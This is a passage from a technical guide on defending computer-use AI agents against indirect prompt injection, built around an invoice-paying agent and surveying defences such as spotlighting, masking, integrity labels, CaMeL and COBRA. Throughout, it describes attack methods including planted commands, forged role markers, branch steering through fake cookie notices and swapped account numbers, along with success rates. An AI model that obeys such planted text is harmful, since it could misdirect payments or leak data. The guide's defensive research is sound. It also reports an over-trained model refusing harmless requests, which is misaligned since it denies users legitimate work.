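A false sign-in notice can look exactly like a genuine one, so a detector that examines only the screen has little evidence to tell them apart. But the two notices have different authors. Provenance is the record of who wrote a piece of content and how it reached the model. With that record, the company can check who wrote a sentence and whether that person may give the agent orders, and an attacker can't change either fact by rewording the text.

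The company and the clerk may give the invoice agent orders. A supplier may state what it charges and when payment is due, but may not decide which checks the agent runs. The payment system's vendor may not give orders either, but the agent has to trust the vendor's button labels to use the program.

### Marks and rankings in text-only systems

Software that assembles a prompt from text can track where each piece came from and mark it. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tests three kinds of mark. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the untrusted document and tells the model not to obey anything between them. Datamarking replaces every space in the document with a special character, so the mark runs through the whole text. Encoding converts the document into a code such as base64, which a capable model can read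 but which looks nothing like a normal request.

Hines and colleagues planted a command in 1,000 documents telling the model to reply with a single keyword, and counted an attack as successful if it did. When nothing marked the documents' text, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the command in 50% to 60% of cases when summarising them. Delimiters roughly halved that rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1% and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at its tasks, so they recommended it only for the strongest models of the time.

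Spotlighting has not held up against adaptive attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested it on AgentDojo. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human testers found another 265 successful attacks.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the Gemini team inserted a mark every eight characters and found that this helped mainly by breaking the planted command into unfamiliar tokens, which suggests that the marks never worked quite as intended. The team expected the method to work poorly in some languages, so the wholesaler would have to test it separately in German, Polish, Arabic and Japanese. *PARSE* (2026) points out that spotlighting gives the model no signal when the planted text imitates the document around it, as a sentence among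 an invoice's payment terms would.

Developers have also tried to train models to rank sources. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, ranked the system prompt first, the user's messages second, the model's own output third and tool results, such as web pages, last. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow lower-ranked instructions that were consistent with higher-ranked ones, and to answer as though it had never seen those that conflicted. They assumed that every instruction in a tool result should be ignored. The training improved resistance to system prompt extraction by 63%, but the model also refused some harmless requests.

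Current models vary widely in how well they follow this ranking. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations with fixed conflicts between instructions. On average, the models followed the system prompt over the user in 84.6% of cases, but followed the user's task over text in a tool result in only 69.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on conflicts with tool results, and Qwen 3 235B scored 5.4%. Adding a detailed warning about injection raised the average from 63.4% to 76.2%. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that some of the eight models it tested favoured the user over the system prompt, and that for others the source made no difference.

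Further training helps models keep to the ranking. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacker model that kept revising its messages. Against adaptive human attackers, the share of cases in which GPT-5-Mini kept to the ranking rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about one attack in eight still succeeded.

A ranking also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) cites ChatInject, an attack that makes a tool result appear to have a higher rank by forging the markers that separate the system prompt, the user's messages and tool results. A model that reliably obeys the system prompt will then give the forged text more weight.

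### How a screenshot loses the marks

A browser window may show an address bar, the site's own menus, an advertisement and a stranger's comment. These come from different sources, and the browser keeps them separate in memory. When it draws the window, it converts them all into a single grid of colour values, with no record of who supplied each pixel.

The agent usually receives the whole screenshot as one tool result, so ranking text by source gives everything in it the same rank. A high rank gives the comment authority, while a low one leaves the agent with no more reason to believe the payment system's labels than to believe the comment. An operator could draw a coloured frame around the comment to mark its source, but an attacker could draw the same frame inside an image.

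This problem is less severe for text-only agents. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent that calls tools can plan from the tools' descriptions before it reads any untrusted content. A web agent, however, has to look at the page before it can do anything.

### Recovering the origin of each region

A page's code often keeps information about where text came from that a screenshot loses. Comments, reviews and listings usually have their own components in the code, which software can recognise without reading the words inside. Nikolić and colleagues replace these components with placeholders labelled, for example, "user comment", before the browser draws the page for the agent. They needed 15 to 30 hand-written rules per site to cover GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit.

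The web address that content comes from is a cruder guide. Nikolić and colleagues describe how Google's Chrome hides embedded frames from its agent if they come from sites unrelated to the user's task. This can hide an outside advertisement, but not a stranger's comment on GitLab, which comes from GitLab's own address.

When the agent needs information from a hidden region, the software can show only that region to a separate model. Nikolić and colleagues' design makes a separate model call for each hidden element, with no memory of the others. A review containing an instruction to rate every product highly can therefore distort only the model's reading of that review. None of the strengthened WASP attacks succeeded against this design. On the team's ten test websites, it cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much per task as an unprotected agent.

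Masking can also prevent misdirected clicks. An agent may correctly decide to fill in the Description field but click on the Title field because an advertisement misled it about the position. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the masked screen both to choose the action and to find the target. In runs without attacks, it completed 53.55% of 400 tasks on imitation websites, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent, averaged over three models and five runs per task. The security argument is a proof, which assumes that the software has labelled as untrusted everything an attacker can write.

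### Masking before the image reaches the model

The software has to overwrite the untrusted pixels before the encoder receives the image. It would be simpler to send the full screenshot and tell the model which rectangles to disregard, or to discard the visual tokens for those rectangles. The attention-blocking experiment by Liu and colleagues is evidence against both, because the encoder had already spread the planted command to tokens elsewhere on the page. Other encoders may spread commands less, but masking the pixels first is safe either way.

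The same rule applies to every image the agent receives, including zoomed views and old screenshots in its history. The software also has to read the page's structure and take the screenshot at the same moment. If a pop-up opens in between, the mask will cover the wrong part of the screen.

### Integrity labels and the bank account number

Masking controls what the agent sees, but a value that someone extracts from a hidden region also needs a record of its origin. An integrity label provides one by recording whether untrusted content could have influenced the value. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use two such labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. If software or a model derives a value z from x and y, the label of z is

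ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y

where ⊔ picks the less trusted of the two labels, so T ⊔ U = U. A result is only as trusted as its least trusted input. Everything in a model's prompt counts as an input, so once the agent has read a stranger's comment, its later decisions are untrusted too.

On the invoice job, the rule works like this:

| Value | Where it comes from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Request to enter today's invoices | The clerk | Trusted |
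| Account number printed on the invoice | The supplier | Untrusted |
| The same number after OCR and tidying up | The invoice | Untrusted |
| Account numbers in the company's supplier register | Staff who confirmed them with each supplier | Trusted |
| The register's number for the supplier named on the invoice | The register and the invoice | Untrusted |

Reformatting the account number printed on the invoice doesn't make it trusted. Neither does asking a second model whether it looks right, because that model reads the same invoice. If the company requires a trusted account number for every payment, the software stops the payment. It can go ahead only if someone or something endorses the number, which means deliberately relabelling it as trusted.

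A safe endorsement uses ordinary code to compare the printed number with the one in the register. If they match, the payment can go ahead. If they differ, the software holds the invoice for a person to review.

The last row of the table is untrusted because the invoice determined which entry the agent looked up. An attacker could therefore name a different registered supplier, but couldn't introduce a new account. The company may accept that much influence if it checks the amount against its own purchase orders.

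The label also has to stay with the text when it is stored. Suppose the payment system saves the bank details from a new supplier's first invoice without a label. The next month, the agent will check the account number on the supplier's new invoice against what looks like the company's own record, and the two will match.

Choudhary and colleagues allow untrusted text to fill a field that the agent chose in advance, such as a review copied into a Description field. The review can't change which field it fills or what action the agent takes. But if the company allowed the same for an account number field, a thief's account number could be entered without breaking any of the system's guarantees. Payments therefore need a check on the value itself as well as control over which field it fills.

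### An agent that starts with the whole screen hidden

Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, combine masking, labels and endorsement in an agent called SA-CUA. Its software first hides all content that websites and programs display, leaving visible only the browser's controls and the programs' own menus and toolbars. It then uncovers the regions it has a reason to trust. If it wrongly leaves a region hidden, the agent misses useful information but isn't exposed to an attacker. A region counts as untrusted if anyone except the site's operator can change what it displays.

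The rules for uncovering regions are based on the accessibility tree, which also covers desktop programs outside the browser. A language model proposes them in advance for each type of page or program. It sees the tree with every piece of text replaced by its length, so nothing an attacker wrote can influence the proposal. A later check against the real text can only withdraw trust. Any part of the picture with no entry in the tree stays hidden.

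To test the rules, Seip and colleagues labelled 160 screens from 18 web domains and 13 desktop programs by hand. The software kept all the untrusted free text hidden, but it also hid 62% to 77% of the trusted elements, depending on which model proposed the rules. They also tested the opposite approach, from Nikolić and colleagues, which shows everything except what the rules hide. It wrongly hid about 5% of the trusted web elements but left 37% to 44% of the untrusted free text visible.

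Nikolić and colleagues had reported much better results for their automatic rules, which missed none of the kinds of untrusted element on Reddit, about 7% of them on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab. But they used a different model, defined untrusted content more narrowly, tested only three sites and counted kinds of element instead of individual elements. Their main design also expects site owners to supply the labels. A deployer who has to generate labels for many sites should give more weight to the harsher test.

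A second model can read the hidden regions of the screen. It returns each value in a sealed variable that the main agent can pass to the user but can't read, type or otherwise act on until the software has endorsed it. A component that never sees the value works out from trusted sources what it should be, and ordinary code compares the two to decide whether to endorse it. Because no model judges the value, text inside it can't persuade a model to endorse it.

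The table shows results in per cent, without and with this protection. The third row covers attacks that swap in a false value of the expected kind, such as a lookalike email address. The last two rows contain no attacks.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen3.8-27B | Tasks completed, Qwen3.8-27B | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-5.6-Luna | Tasks completed, GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 cases adapted from WASP | 4.8 → 0 | 81.7 → 88.9 | 7.1 → 0 | 97.6 → 100 |
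| 65 cases adapted from RedTeamCUA | 46.2 → 0 | 95.4 → 86.2 | 38.5 → 0 | 98.5 → 81.5 |
| 78 cases with swapped values | 43.6 → 0 | 53.4 → 50.9 | 38.5 → 0 | 60.3 → 69.2 |
| 36 OSWorld tasks | – | 58.3 → 30.6 | – | 58.3 → 38.9 |
| 99 tasks from Nikolić and colleagues | – | 90.9 → 50.5 | – | 91.9 → 49.5 |

An attack counted as successful if it left the machine or website in the state the attacker wanted. Each case was run three times with Qwen, where one success was enough to count, and once with GPT-5.6-Luna. With no successes in 185 attack cases, the true success rate for such attacks could still be about 1.6%, so the case for the agent rests more on its design than on these counts. CaMeL's computer-use version also stopped every attack, but with Qwen it completed only 18.5% of the RedTeamCUA cases.

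The losses on harmless tasks are large. Seip and colleagues explain that several of those tasks require the agent to act on information it cannot independently verify. The protected agent also used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected one, or 4.2 times as many with caching.

This design suits paying known suppliers better than it suits most work, because the company already has a register to check against. The accessibility tree contains none of the words in a scanned invoice, so the main agent would not see the scan. The scan should be hidden from it, because the supplier controls the entire page, including any stamp that looks like the company's own.

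One of the agent's shortcuts would be dangerous for payments. It uncovers short items such as prices, dates and reference numbers because they are too limited to express a command, but a false account number can misdirect a payment without any command. The shortcut left about 60% of the short untrusted values visible, compared with 6% to 7% without it, so the wholesaler should switch it off.

The endorsements are also only as reliable as their sources. Seip and colleagues treat GitHub as a reference, even though strangers can write there, because some tasks would otherwise be impossible. The design doesn't protect secrets either, so the agent could still post confidential information in public.

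A strong model may resist many of these attacks without masking. Seip and colleagues tried ten difficult cases on Anthropic's computer-use service with its default protections. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten, and Claude Sonnet 5 failed to resist two. Both were emails from a lookalike sender, and the model sent the impersonator a sales report. Comparing the sender's address with the company's contact list would have caught both.

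### A planner that knows the labels

Strict labels can stop an agent so often that people have to approve much of its work. Kolluri and colleagues designed Prudentia, a planner meant to avoid these interruptions. It has access to the label of everything in its context and to information about which actions require trusted inputs. Untrusted results stay in closed variables. Before opening one, the planner must output a reason and a list of the actions it plans to take afterwards.

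It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of content once, instead of approving each action that follows. If an email contains ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten. This saves time, but a user who endorses an email after a glance also endorses any pale or hidden sentence in it. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these requests to future work, but suggest that the requests show the user the labels and the origin of the data.

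Like Prudentia, the earlier agent FIDES tracks labels, but its planner doesn't know the rules. On AgentDojo with the o4-mini model, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and FIDES 75.7%, but Prudentia needed 19.2 human decisions over all its completed tasks, while FIDES needed 36.8. With o3-mini and no human help, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks, FIDES 50.1%, and an agent without labels that needs approval for every consequential action 24.3%. No attack can succeed in this setup if the labels are right and people reject harmful requests.

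When the agent didn't use labels, planted text diverted it in 14.6% to 61.1% of WASP cases, depending on the model and site. Planted text never diverted Prudentia, which needed no human decisions and, with every model, completed at least as many of the user's tasks as the agent without labels. With o3-mini on the copy of Reddit, Prudentia completed 58.3% of tasks, compared with 25.0% for the agent without labels, because the planted text didn't distract it.

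The WASP tasks were easy to protect because an agent can post a comment or vote for a post without reading what strangers wrote, whereas the invoice agent has to use the supplier's information. Prudentia also received each page as a text list with the user-written parts already marked, so these results don't show that it could label a screenshot. Kolluri and colleagues supply a way to plan with labels, but an agent that sees only screenshots would still need something like SA-CUA's rules to produce the labels.

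### Signed PDFs and content credentials

A supplier can sign an invoice digitally. The supplier's software computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key, and a certificate links that key to the supplier's name. The wholesaler's software can then check who signed the file and whether the signed part has changed since. PDFs allow additions after signing, so the software also has to confirm that the signature covers everything on the page.

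Content credentials similarly record the origin of photographs and other media. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A signed record attached to the file can list the camera or program that produced it and any later edits. Many programs drop this record when they convert or shrink a file, so a missing record proves little. If someone photographs a paper invoice, the record can include the camera and the time, but it can't establish who wrote the invoice.

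Neither technology can show that a file's text is harmless. A dishonest supplier can sign an invoice that contains a planted command, and so can a criminal who has broken into an honest supplier's computer. A criminal can also obtain a valid certificate for a company with a name similar to the supplier's. A signature also doesn't confer authority, so even a genuine supplier has no right to tell the agent to skip the check on new bank details.

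Both kinds of check have to happen outside the model, on the original file. A screenshot can show the viewer's message that the signature is valid, but it doesn't contain the signature itself, and an attacker can draw the same message on the page. The wholesaler's software can verify the file before the agent opens it and compare the certificate with the one in the supplier register. A match makes it more likely that the invoice came from the named supplier, but the text should keep its untrusted label.

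## Keeping the planner away from what is on the screen

An agent has to read an invoice to pay it, but the text may not be safe to obey even if the invoice has a valid signature. Privilege separation assigns the reading to a component that can't decide on actions. A second component decides on actions without seeing any untrusted content, so it can't follow instructions written on the invoice. The invoice's text can still mislead the first component.

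### One model with tools and one without

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed this arrangement for assistants that handle private data such as email. The privileged model, or planner, takes the user's requests and can use tools. The quarantined model, or reader, processes untrusted content and has no tools. The designer assumes an attacker could take over the reader at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between the two models.

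If a clerk asks for a summary of the latest email, the planner instructs the controller to fetch it, and the controller stores the text under a name such as $VAR1. The planner then requests a summary of $VAR1, which the reader writes and the controller stores as $VAR2. Finally, the planner instructs the controller to show $VAR2 to the clerk, without having received any of the email's text itself.

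Willison made one exception, allowing the reader's answer to go to the planner if ordinary code can confirm that it is one of a fixed set of categories. *L3M* (2026) describes a recent version for an agent that sorts bug reports. A sealed program hands each report to a fresh reader that has no files and no network access, then reduces its reply to one of three words chosen in advance. A report that hijacks the reader can change only which of the three words the agent receives. This protects the agent only if the agent never opens the report itself. Seip and colleagues add that even a single yes-or-no answer can steer a planner onto a path that suits the attacker.

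Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that leaks untrusted text to the planner would defeat its protection.

### CaMeL and the false address

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the CaMeL system, also pointed out a flaw in the two-model pattern that Willison hadn't seen. Willison (2025) explains it with the paper's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planner never sees the notes, but the reader does, and text planted in them can make the reader return the attacker's address. The assistant then follows the correct steps but sends the document to the attacker.

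In CaMeL, the planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice job, a much simplified program might look like this:

```
invoice  = open_invoice(file)
amount   = ask_reader("total due", invoice)
account  = ask_reader("account number", invoice)
enter_payment(amount, account)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the lines one at a time. It records that `account` came from `invoice` and that the invoice came from outside the company. These records work much like the integrity labels described earlier. Before running `enter_payment`, the interpreter applies a rule the company has written, such as allowing payments only to accounts in the supplier register. If the payment breaks the rule, the interpreter stops or refers the payment to a person.

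The reader only has to extract values, so it can be a small model on the company's own computer. The planner's vendor then never receives the invoices. But someone has to write and update the rules, and people stop reading the exceptions they must approve when there are too many. Debenedetti and colleagues say their own CaMeL system doesn't fully solve prompt injection.

### Why clicks are harder to plan than emails

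AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test CaMeL, gives the agent tools with names and defined inputs. A tool called `send_email` always sends an email, so a designer can write a rule for it. But a click at the same point on the screen might open a preview or confirm a bank transfer, depending on what the program is displaying, so the coordinates alone don't determine which rule the interpreter should apply.

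The planner also can't specify the coordinates in advance. An ordinary computer-use agent looks at the screen before every step, which is how hostile text reaches it. A planner that can't see the screen has to allow for a closed browser, an expired session, a cookie notice over the form and a button with an unexpected name.

A company can avoid much of this if its payment system has a programming interface with named operations such as "enter payment". *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) recommends planning web tasks in advance and running them through such interfaces where possible. But *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), which presents a web agent called Baya, notes that today's websites don't give planners a stable description of the actions available on them. Baya is meant only for tasks whose steps the planner can determine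 beforehand, and it doesn't try to stop an attacker from supplying false data.

### A complete plan written before the agent looks

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that click and type in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, a paper from January 2026 that they revised in June. They argue that although the number of possible screens is practically unlimited, the situations an agent could face at any one step are predictable enough for a planner to write a fallback for each. Their agent works in four stages:

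1. **Plan.** The planner receives the user's request, a list of functions and general advice on using a computer. It writes the whole program, with its branches and loops, before the reader sees the screen.
2. **Observe.** The program has the reader, a vision-language model, describe the screenshot, or it fetches the list of elements on the page.
3. **Verify.** Another isolated model call compares this description with a condition in the plan, such as "the payment form is open". It returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN, and the interpreter takes the matching branch.
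4. **Act.** The reader locates a button from a description in the plan. The program clicks there and checks whether the screen changed. If it didn't, the program can try another description or search the element list instead.

The planner never receives the answers. The general advice covers routines that most tasks share, such as closing cookie notices, checking whether a browser is open and recovering from a failed click. On 60 tasks with three tries each, the agent completed 58.3% with this method and 18.3% with a basic prompt.

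The plans are long because they have to cover so many situations. These are averages per plan:

| | AgentDojo | Computer use, basic prompt | Computer use, observe-verify-act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Function calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

Roughly half of the steps in a full plan are fallbacks that don't run on a given occasion.

Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's rules about data because those rules have nothing to check in a click. They added two redundant checks instead. In one, a separate model compares the reader's answer with the page's code. In the other, a second model, usually from a different company, reviews the screenshot and the answer. If either check finds signs of an attack, the run stops.

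### How much work the agent still completes

Foerster and colleagues report that their design retains up to 57% of a large commercial model's performance and improves a small open model's by up to 19%. Both figures are worse when the systems being compared get the same number of tries.

The first figure is based on the 109 tasks in OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed in one try without protection. With Claude as the reader, the protected agent completed 56.9% of them within five tries, but only 28.4% on the first. Choosing tasks this way overstates the loss a little, because the unprotected agent would probably fail some of the same tasks if it ran again.

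The second figure is for agents using the small model UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which completed 29.0% of tasks with protection and 24.4% without it. However, the protected agent had three tries and the unprotected one had only one. Both percentages include 30 tasks that the benchmark automatically counts as successes. When each agent had one try, the protected agent completed 15.0% of the other 339 tasks and the unprotected one completed 17.7%.

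Results over several tries are useful only if someone can pick out the successful try. That may be realistic when an agent is changing a font, but an invoice agent that fails on its first try may already have entered a payment, so its operator should look at the first-try figures.

The choice of planner affected task completion more than the choice of reader. With each of three readers, the agent completed between 65.0% and 68.3% of the 60 tasks within five tries. When Foerster and colleagues tried nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 completed 12, Grok-4 completed 10, and none of the others completed more than six. All nine planners date from 2025, so newer ones might do better.

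Later tests by other teams don't show that improvement yet. Seip and colleagues ran the design with two newer planners on 36 harmless OSWorld tasks, and it completed 8.3% with either one, compared with 58.3% for an unprotected agent. Choudhary and colleagues tested it on 400 tasks on imitation websites, where it completed 13.17%, compared with 55.12% without protection. Both teams were comparing the design with their own systems and may have spent less effort tuning it, but the losses are so large that tuning probably doesn't explain all of them.

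One typical failure in Seip and colleagues' tests began when the agent tried to click a link that wasn't clickable. An ordinary agent would look at the screen again and choose another route, but an agent following a fixed plan can recover only if the planner foresaw the problem. *Twin Agent* (2026) makes a similar point about long jobs such as software engineering, where an agent has to keep revising its strategy as results come in.

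The basic design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and adding the redundant checks raised that to 6.57 times.

### Protecting the plan and protecting the data

This design guarantees control-flow integrity, meaning that every action the program runs comes from the plan, and the plan comes only from the user's request. If the plan contains no step for forwarding email, a sentence on an invoice can't add one. The guarantee holds whatever the sentence's language, type size or wording, because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

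Data-flow integrity is separate from control-flow integrity. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) defines it as keeping the outcome within what the user authorised, even when the run depends on untrusted data. It covers both which branch the agent takes and what values it types. An agent can have perfect control-flow integrity and still pay a thief, because entering a payment was already a step in the plan.

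Foerster and colleagues consider a fraudulent transfer one of the harder attacks to carry out on their design. The user's plan must already include a transfer, the agent must be logged in when it reads the hostile text, and the attacker must falsify at least two answers consistently, such as the positions of the recipient field and the confirm button. These requirements are real obstacles when an agent is only looking up the weather, but the invoice agent enters payments every morning while logged in. Its plan also copies the account number from the supplier's own document, so one false answer may be enough.

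### Steering a plan into the wrong branch

Branch steering is an attack in which false observations lead the program down a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated it with an advertisement made to look like a cookie notice. Almost every plan for a web task includes a branch for closing such notices, so the agent was following its plan correctly when it clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

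The redundant checks were unreliable against this attack. The check against the page's code flagged it in six of ten runs. The check by a second model flagged a more elaborate version in five of ten. On 17 harmless tasks with up to five tries each, the first check raised false alarms in four tasks and the second in three, nearly always because it mistook a genuine cookie notice for a fake. Foerster and colleagues also built an advertisement whose altered pixels made the reader choose the wrong link and give a plausible reason for it. The advertisement got past both checks, even at settings strict enough to cause many false alarms.

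Zingrillo and colleagues tested branch steering more widely with STEER-Bench, a set of 101 tasks that range from bank transfers to adjusting a patient's dose. An attack counted as successful if the environment's records showed the harmful outcome specified for that task. In the 74 attack cases that every agent could run, attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8% against Foerster and colleagues' design. When the attacker changed only a value, such as the amount on an invoice, and left the action and its destination alone, the success rate was 96% for both agents, so the fixed plan gave no measurable protection against that kind of attack.

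Nine of the cases were attempts to make the agent do something that wasn't in its plan. The harmful outcome still occurred in 89% of these, although the fixed plan should rule out new steps. A misdirected click could explain this, because a program that runs only its planned steps can still press the wrong button during one of them.

Seip and colleagues got the opposite result, with no successful attacks on the same design. The two teams used different models and tasks, and Zingrillo and colleagues built their cases around choices and values that the plan already contained. Seip and colleagues' 78 cases with swapped values are the most similar to these. In those 78 cases, with the Qwen planner, 81.2% of the protected runs ended without achieving either the user's goal or the attacker's. An agent that usually gets stuck is hard to exploit, so the lack of successful attacks is weak evidence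 that the design protects data.

The reader can also be wrong about where a button is. On one forum task, Choudhary and colleagues showed that text planted on the page could make the agent click the wrong control even though its plan had not changed.

### Limits that the planner sets for each branch

Zingrillo and colleagues' own defence, COBRA, has the planner set limits on each branch before the run starts: which websites the branch may contact, which operations it may use there and which values it may send. The software checks these limits when the browser sends a request. By then it is clear what the click will do, because a request to submit a payment differs from a request to open a preview.

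None of the 199 attacks in the full STEER-Bench succeeded against COBRA. When the researchers switched off the protection that each group of attacks targeted, 174 succeeded. COBRA blocked legitimate actions in four of 138 harmless cases. But the limits depend on how well the planner understands the request. In a separate check of 30 cases, the planner wrote correct limits in 28, but made them too strict in one and too loose in another.

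COBRA also needs a description of each site's operations. In a test on WASP's forum and code-hosting site, all 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded when COBRA had only a list of permitted sites, and none succeeded once it had descriptions of the sites' operations. Emails sent from a desktop program and files written to disk don't pass through these checks, and neither do some values. For example, if a shop's checkout request lists the items but not the total, COBRA has to read the price from the screen, where it may not be able to tell the shop's figure from one in an advertisement.

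Writing the plan in advance makes COBRA less capable. With Claude Sonnet 5 as both planner and reader, it completed 38.8% of 361 desktop tasks within five tries, compared with 51.0% for an ordinary agent using the same model. Merging five candidate plans into one larger program recovered part of the loss. The merged plans succeeded on the first try at 27 of 55 tasks that COBRA had completed only on a later try.

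The main difficulty for the invoice agent is getting the permitted values from a trusted source. If a request leaves out an important value and no trusted source supplies it, COBRA is meant to ask the user, and it did so in 20 of 22 such cases. A clerk who says "enter today's invoices" hasn't given any amounts, so unless the planner can rely on another record, the clerk would have to supply each one by hand. That is most of the work the agent was supposed to save.

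### Secure-CUA's short program for each action

Choudhary and colleagues keep untrusted content away from the planner without making it plan the whole task before seeing the screen. Their agent, Secure-CUA, writes a new program for every action. The software first covers untrusted regions of the screen, as described earlier, and gives each a number and a short label. The label might identify the region as a paragraph of about 120 characters, but it doesn't include the words.

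The planner looks at the covered screen and writes a short program that chooses the next action. The program can ask an isolated reader about a numbered region, but it must fix the type of answer in advance. Numbers, true-or-false answers and choices from a set list can determine which branch of the program runs. The program can only compare free text with words the planner wrote beforehand, type it into a field or return it to the user. It can't use the text to choose which button or field to click.

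A third model then finds the chosen button or field on the covered screen. The software checks that the element at that position permits the action, inserts any sealed text and carries out the action. Afterwards it covers the new screen, and the planner writes the next program. If a click fails, the planner can detect the failure and try something else.

In a simplified version of the researchers' notation, the next action a has to satisfy

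a = f(T, g(U))

where T is the trusted part of the screen and U the untrusted part. The function g stands for the questions that the program asks about U, and f stands for the ways it may use the answers. The planner fixes both before the reader opens U, so hostile text can change the answers but not the questions or their permitted uses. A second condition requires the click to land on the target named in a, whatever U contains, which depends on the third model locating that target correctly.

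Secure-CUA completed an average of 53.55% of the website tasks, four times the rate for the plan written in advance and close to that of an unprotected agent. Results varied widely among the three models tested. Gemini 3.8 Flash did better with the protection on all four sites, by 20.4 percentage points on a shop's administration pages, while Claude Opus 5 lost up to 13.4 points. Choudhary and colleagues suggest that dividing the work among several components may help on crowded pages, because the planner has less to process.

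About a fifth of the programs included questions about hidden content, and the average task needed 11 questions. Nearly half of the questions called for free-text answers, so a design that allowed only numbers and fixed choices would have failed at many ordinary tasks. Secure-CUA used about 10% more tokens than the unprotected agent and took about three times as long, averaging seven minutes per task.

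All 6,000 runs were on harmless tasks, so the case for Secure-CUA's security still rests on the proof mentioned earlier and on hand-written labelling rules, 18 for the forum and 123 for the shop's administration pages. Secure-CUA also doesn't check whether an answer is true, so a deployer who chooses it for its high completion rate would have to add the kind of verification that Seip and colleagues built into their agent.

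### The invoice job under a fixed plan

A fixed plan suits the wholesaler's job better than it suits most of the tasks in these tests. The agent uses the same few screens every morning, so the company doesn't need a new plan for each request. A model can draft the program once, and an engineer can then test it on old invoices, read every branch and reuse it until the payment system changes. Foerster and colleagues list being able to inspect a plan before it runs as one of the advantages of their design.

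For each file in the folder, the program has the reader extract the supplier's name, the order number, the amount and the account number. It opens the payment form, fills it in and submits it. Hostile text on an invoice can't add a second payment, forward the clerk's email or change a password, because the program contains no such steps. It can still affect the steps that do exist:

| Step in the plan | What hostile text could still cause | Check by ordinary software |
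|---|---|---|
| Take the next file | Nothing, but an extra file means an extra payment | Pay each purchase order only once |
| Read the supplier and order number | A match with some other order | The order is open and belongs to that supplier |
| Read the amount | A false amount | Compare it with the purchase order |
| Read the account number | A thief's account | Compare it with the supplier register |
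| Find the submit button | A click on a different control | Compare the payments entered with the approved list |

The purchase order is a useful reference because the wholesaler's own staff wrote it before the invoice arrived. Suppose the order is for 4,180 euros and a line of pale print makes the reader return 41,800. Ordinary code compares the two numbers and holds the payment. The same check catches an invoice that openly lists the wrong amount and contains no planted instruction.

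The order number comes from the invoice, so an attacker who knows about other open orders could choose among them. The attacker has little to gain from this if the order must belong to the named supplier and the warehouse must have confirmed delivery. The company may want to allow small differences for freight or rounding. A tolerance of 2% would let an attacker add up to 83.60 euros to this invoice without triggering the check, so the company should also watch the total of these differences for each supplier.

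In the first row of the table, the program repeats its steps for every file, so anyone who can put a file in the folder can make the loop run again without breaking the plan. COBRA has the same gap, because it checks each request separately and doesn't limit how many permitted requests the agent makes. The wholesaler's software therefore has to mark each order as paid and refuse a second payment.

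The engineer should also remove branches that rely too heavily on a supplier's statements. To cover more cases, a planner might add a branch that updates the supplier register when an invoice includes new bank details, or one that skips the order check when there is an "approved" stamp. Either would let a false observation bypass the checks in the table. Notices of new bank details and invoices with no purchase order, such as those for rent or electricity, should go to a person who calls the supplier on a number already on file.

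## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Even with a fixed plan and careful checks, the wholesaler should assume that some planted instruction will eventually work. An attack that rarely succeeds becomes dangerous when the attacker can repeat it. With a success rate of p per attempt, the earlier formula for the chance of at least one success in three runs extends to n independent attempts:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

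An attack that succeeds on 1% of attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. To keep that chance to 1%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.01%.

Staff can cut these odds by noticing failed attempts. Suppose they notice a share q of the failures and shut the attacker out for good the first time they notice one. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then

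p / (p + q − pq)

With p at 1% and q at only 10%, that is about 9%. The wholesaler should therefore investigate any invoice that fails a check, because quietly correcting it lets the attacker try again without consequences. But 9% is still too high for a company's bank account, so the wholesaler also has to limit what a successful attack can do.

### Fewer accounts and saved logins

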